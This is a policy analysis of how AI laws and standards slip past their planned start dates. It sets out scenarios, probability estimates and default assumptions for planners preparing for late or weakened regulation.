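If a legislature adopts a testing law in January 2027 that is due to apply after 24 months, a schedule ratio of 1.0 means the law starts on time. Ratios of 1.3 and 1.7, which are close to those of the EU's two groups of high-risk systems, would extend the wait to 31 and 41 months.

Whether that matters depends on when the capability arrives. *What's the short timeline plan?* considers it plausible that AI will be able to replace a top researcher at a leading AI company by 2027. *AI 2040* has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if governments don't act. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) see a real possibility that AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution will arrive within ten years, by 2036. These are different events, so the table uses their dates only as early, middle and late test cases for a plan.

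| Schedule ratio | Law applies | Capability at end of 2027 | Capability in January 2030 | Capability in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | January 2029 | Too late | 12 months early | In time |
| 1.3 | August 2029 | Too late | 5 months early | In time |
| 1.7 | June 2030 | Too late | 5 months late | In time |

Slippage changes the result only for the middle date. If the capability arrives by the end of 2027, even a law that takes effect on schedule is a year late, so the planner needs something other than a new law with a two-year wait. If it arrives in 2036, even the slowest version of the law takes effect more than five years earlier, so the planner should worry more about the law's content than its date.

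Planners can also work backwards from the date they need the law to apply. For it to apply by January 2030 at a ratio of 1.7, the legislature would have had to adopt it by August 2026, a date that is already behind us. At a ratio of 1.3, the legislature has until June 2027. If the law had only a six-month wait between adoption and application, the legislature could adopt it as late as early 2029, even at a ratio of 1.7.

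All of these dates leave out the time before adoption, which for the EU AI Act was more than three years.

A law that starts in time can still fail in other ways. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 70% chance of each of four things: the legislature adopts the law, the content stays intact, the supporting standards are ready, and the regulator enforces it. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them happen is

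$$0.7\times0.7\times0.7\times0.7\approx 0.24$$

or 24%. If they always succeed or fail together, it is 70%. The truth is probably somewhere between, because a government that cares about a law is likelier to defend its text and fund its regulator. For example, if adoption has a 70% chance and each later step has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the result is 51%.

The chance could also be lower than 24%, because success at one step sometimes causes failure at another. For example, the concession that secured adoption of New York's RAISE Act also removed the law's strongest provision. A planner who estimates the chance of adoption from one case and the chance that the content stays intact from another would miss that connection.

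The record supports only a 5–35% chance that standards, guidance and new authorities arrive on time, so 70% is too high for standards. Using 20% instead lowers the chance that all four conditions hold to 7% if they are independent, and it can't exceed 20% however closely they are linked. A law that doesn't need standards would have to meet only the other three conditions, and its chance would be 34% if they are independent, nearly five times as high.

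Long chains of conditions are a problem in technical plans too. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions in Google's April 2025 safety plan and argues that the plan fails if any of them fails. Even if each condition independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight would hold is only 43%.

### Measuring delay in AI progress

The EU postponed its requirements for listed high-risk uses of AI by 16 months. One way to judge the length of that delay is by how much the best models improve over that period.

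Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. Sixteen months at that rate is

$$14\times\frac{16}{12}\approx 19\text{ points}$$

Two actual models show a similar gap. OpenAI's o1 scored about 143 in December 2024, and its GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 162 in April 2026, 16 months later. The gap could be as small as 15 points or as large as 24 if the two scores are at opposite ends of their 90% ranges.

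| Interval | Length | Points at 14 a year |
|---|---|---|
| China's planned wait for its generative AI rule | 36 days | 1 |
| Colorado's delay to its AI Act | 334 days | 13 |
| EU delay to listed high-risk duties | 16 months | 19 |
| Colorado's planned wait | 625 days | 24 |
| EU planned wait for listed high-risk duties | 24 months | 28 |

In both Colorado and the EU, models were expected to improve more between the law's passage and its original start date than during the delay that followed. So even a law that starts on time may apply to technology very different from what its drafters knew.

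Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which makes 19 points slightly less than the difference between those two models. Because the scale has no true zero, a score of 162 doesn't mean a model is 13% more capable than one at 143.

According to Epoch AI, a five-point gain on the index roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes about half the time. The relation may have changed since then, but if it still held, 19 points would be almost four doublings, enough to go from a model that can do one-hour tasks to one that can do 14-hour tasks.

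The scale itself is more doubtful. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, because the size of each step depends on modelling assumptions, so equal steps needn't be equal gains in ability. It also suggests that some of the acceleration since 2024 may come from how benchmarks measure models. Before reasoning models, Epoch AI's trend was six points a year, and at that rate a 16-month delay would mean only eight points less progress.

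The pace of AI progress could also increase. Globaia reports that METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic found no clear bottleneck to progress over the next 12 months and a significant risk of faster acceleration. That was a subjective estimate for one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

More points don't mean proportionally more danger either. A biased CV-sorting program harms applicants every month it goes unregulated, whether or not the best models improve. Capability matters much more for a law on biological weapons or loss of control, because a delay may mean the law comes after the first dangerous model.

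### Ways to prepare for a late or weak rule

| Response | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Start earlier | Money and staff before the need is certain | Detailed rules may go out of date |
| Set a date for switching to a fallback | Keeping a second plan ready | Most fallbacks are voluntary |
| Rely on several jurisdictions | Separate work in each | They may all retreat for the same reason |
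| Write duties that need no further standards | Less exact duties | Companies can interpret them generously |
| Prepare texts for a crisis | Drafts that may go unused | Little time to find mistakes |

The case for starting early is strongest for building institutions. Winter and Bullock point out that hiring scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing flexible legal powers take years. If governments wait until the risks are unmistakable, the best time to act will probably have passed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues similarly that policies on dangerous capabilities should assume the shorter plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared is worse than building a testing system too soon.

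Detailed rules are riskier to write early. California's vetoed SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model. The final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock also cite a 1992 US law on home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost immediately.

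They recommend letting an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition. That would keep the rule current, but it adds another document that can be late. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report. A statute could reduce this risk by including a definition that applies until the agency replaces it.

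A fallback needs a date, because without one planners can always find a reason to wait. In the worked example, a planner who expects a ratio of 1.3 and needs the law by January 2030 could choose 30 June 2027. If the legislature hasn't adopted the law by then, the planner moves staff and money to state laws, voluntary testing agreements or better security inside companies. The signal to switch should be an event anyone can check, such as adoption of the law or publication of a standard. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that a plan that changes with every new forecast of AI progress is costly to run.

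OpenAI has already named a fallback. Lehane says it will work with other leading labs on safety standards "with or without government support". But competition may undermine these standards as well as the law. Leading developers cited competitors' behaviour as one reason for weakening their promises to pause, and competition is also a common argument against regulation. A fallback that doesn't need rivals to agree, such as funding independent safety research, is less ambitious but more likely to last.

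Relying on several jurisdictions helps if their laws succeed or fail separately. Two laws with a 50% chance each give a 75% chance that at least one works if they are independent, but only 50% if they always succeed or fail together. Large companies may also benefit from using the same material to satisfy more than one law. In May, for instance, OpenAI (2026) published one framework explaining how its practices align with both California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice.

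In the United States, a federal law could also override the state laws that a planner was relying on. Khan warns that Congress could do this before federal tests and standards exist, leaving neither system working. That risk has fallen recently. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI in early December. Each would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place, but none has passed.

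Duties that need no further standards can start soonest. Khan thinks the duty to publish safety frameworks and reports is the most ready part of OpenAI's blueprint, because companies already produce these documents and SB 53 and the EU code supply templates. To prevent companies from hiding inconvenient information, Khan would specify the required contents, set a schedule, and give a regulator the unredacted version. These requirements would only make companies disclose their decisions and couldn't stop a release.

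Drafters of stronger duties should decide what happens if the government is late. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model if CAISI didn't finish the evaluation by the deadline, so an understaffed agency would make the duty nearly useless. The MONITOR Act, one of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe, would require approval before release, so a slow regulator would hold up the model unless the law set a time limit for its decision. Requiring approval is safer if the main concern is catastrophe, but it gives companies a much stronger reason to fight the bill.

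The wording of an agency's task also matters. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that people harmed by a delay can sue only over an action the law requires, so courts will dismiss the case if Congress left the decision to the agency. Congress can also write a penalty for lateness into the statute.

Legislative text for a crisis has to be ready before the crisis starts, as events in September 2026 showed. Lehane declared the policy window open on 9 September. Six days later, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. The next day, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterm elections had essentially gone. Nobody could have drafted and negotiated a good law in that week, and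 even a finished bill still needed congressional leaders to schedule a vote.

### Objections to planning for delay

Expecting a law to be late can help delay it, because companies stop preparing and their lack of preparation becomes an argument for postponement. Something like this probably happened in Colorado after the first postponement. A public fallback plan can add to the problem by letting legislators say that safety is already taken care of. The best answer is to keep campaigning for the original date while spending some money on the assumption that the law will be late.

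*My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* argues that many accounts of AI risk wrongly assumed that the public and governments would pay little attention. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey on European AI policy, most experts expected AI to outpace regulation over the next decade, though one objected that the idea of regulation always lagging was "not universally true". Attention has grown a great deal, but it doesn't guarantee that laws take effect on time. The EU AI Act and Colorado's law were among the most closely watched AI laws in the world, and both were delayed.

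Some deadlines are useful even when agencies miss them. Gersen and O'Connell found that deadlines speed agencies up modestly, and Mastrodimos (2023) adds that they can reorder an agency's priorities and hold it to lawmakers' goals after those lawmakers lose power. But according to a paper by the R Street Institute (2018), Lavertu and Yackee concluded that deadlines increase delay, because agencies set themselves over-optimistic target dates.

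If deadlines do speed up rulemaking, the share that agencies meet is a poor guide to how tight deadlines should be. Suppose an agency would take 24 months to write a rule without a deadline and 20 months with a 12-month deadline. It would miss the deadline by eight months but still finish four months sooner. Campaigners should therefore ask for the 12-month deadline and plan for the rule to arrive in month 20, rather than ask for a later deadline just because the agency is more likely to meet it.

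Delay can also improve a rule. If SB 1047 had come a year later, it could have accounted for DeepSeek's cheaper training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar reason for caution about thresholds based on the computing power used in training: developers can now improve a model's abilities by using more of it when the model answers.

In *Beyond Training* (2026), O'Keefe and Frazier propose deliberately delaying some regulations with "automatability triggers", so that a regulation would take effect only once AI had made compliance cheap enough. This could suit a law on hiring software if AI could soon do most of an audit that now needs a specialist. It suits catastrophic risks badly because a dangerous model might arrive before compliance became cheap. A rule with a trigger also has no set start date, so planners couldn't tell whether it was late.

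The strongest objection is that governments sometimes act much faster than their record suggests. In the summer of 2026, the US government was approving access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 "customer by customer" during its staggered release, according to a memo described in Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*. Tech Brew reported that Anthropic had withdrawn two models two weeks earlier, under an order to cut off access for all foreign nationals. The government did this without a new AI statute from Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The new Congress may also bring legislation sooner than the old one would have.

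A plan should therefore allow for a rule that comes early as well as one that comes late. But rapid executive action may serve a different goal from the planner's, as an order about foreign access does, and a president can end it as quickly as it began. OpenAI accepted the vetting of GPT-5.6 only as a "short-term step" and said it should not become the long-term default. Planners can gather evidence and develop tests while such measures are in force, but they shouldn't cancel the slower work on a lasting law.

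### Default assumptions

The table gives starting assumptions for planners who have no better information. The four long-timetable AI rules that slipped had schedule ratios of 1.17 (the EU's marking rule), 1.45 (California's SB 942), 1.53 (Colorado's AI Act) and 1.67 (the EU's listed high-risk duties), an average of 1.46. Including the EU's transparency duties, which started on time, would lower the average to 1.36, so assuming 1.5 is slightly cautious. Standards have taken longer, and only the first EU standard for the AI Act has a final figure.

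| Kind of commitment | Date to assume | Content to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rule due within a year | The stated date | As adopted, but fines may start later |
| Binding rule due later than that | 1.5 times the planned wait, and test the plan at 1.7 | Main duties may be weaker or exempt existing systems |
| Bill, or promise of a law | None until adoption | None until adoption |
| Standards, guidance and new authorities | Twice the planned time | Incomplete at first, and perhaps voluntary |
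| Administrative task for a US agency | Near the stated date | Mostly done, but a new president may revoke it |
| Agency task that needs a contested legal argument | At least twice the planned time | A proposal before a final rule |
| International agreement | Meetings and reports within months of the stated date | No binding limits on companies |
| Company promise to publish | About an even chance of the stated date | Vague about when the company would stop |
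| Company promise to pause | Unlikely to last two years unchanged | Depends on what rivals do |
| Emergency action by a government | Within weeks of a crisis | Narrow and easy to withdraw |

Planners should adjust these defaults to fit evidence about the particular case. A regulator that is already hiring, a published template or a government that defends its law in court is a reason to expect the stated date to hold. An official proposal to move the date, a missed deadline for standards or an agreement not to enforce is a reason to expect a longer delay. By June 2025, the EU's standards were late and Poland had reportedly proposed moving the dates. A planner who acted on those warnings then would have had about 14 months to prepare a fallback, compared with six days for one who waited for the amending law.
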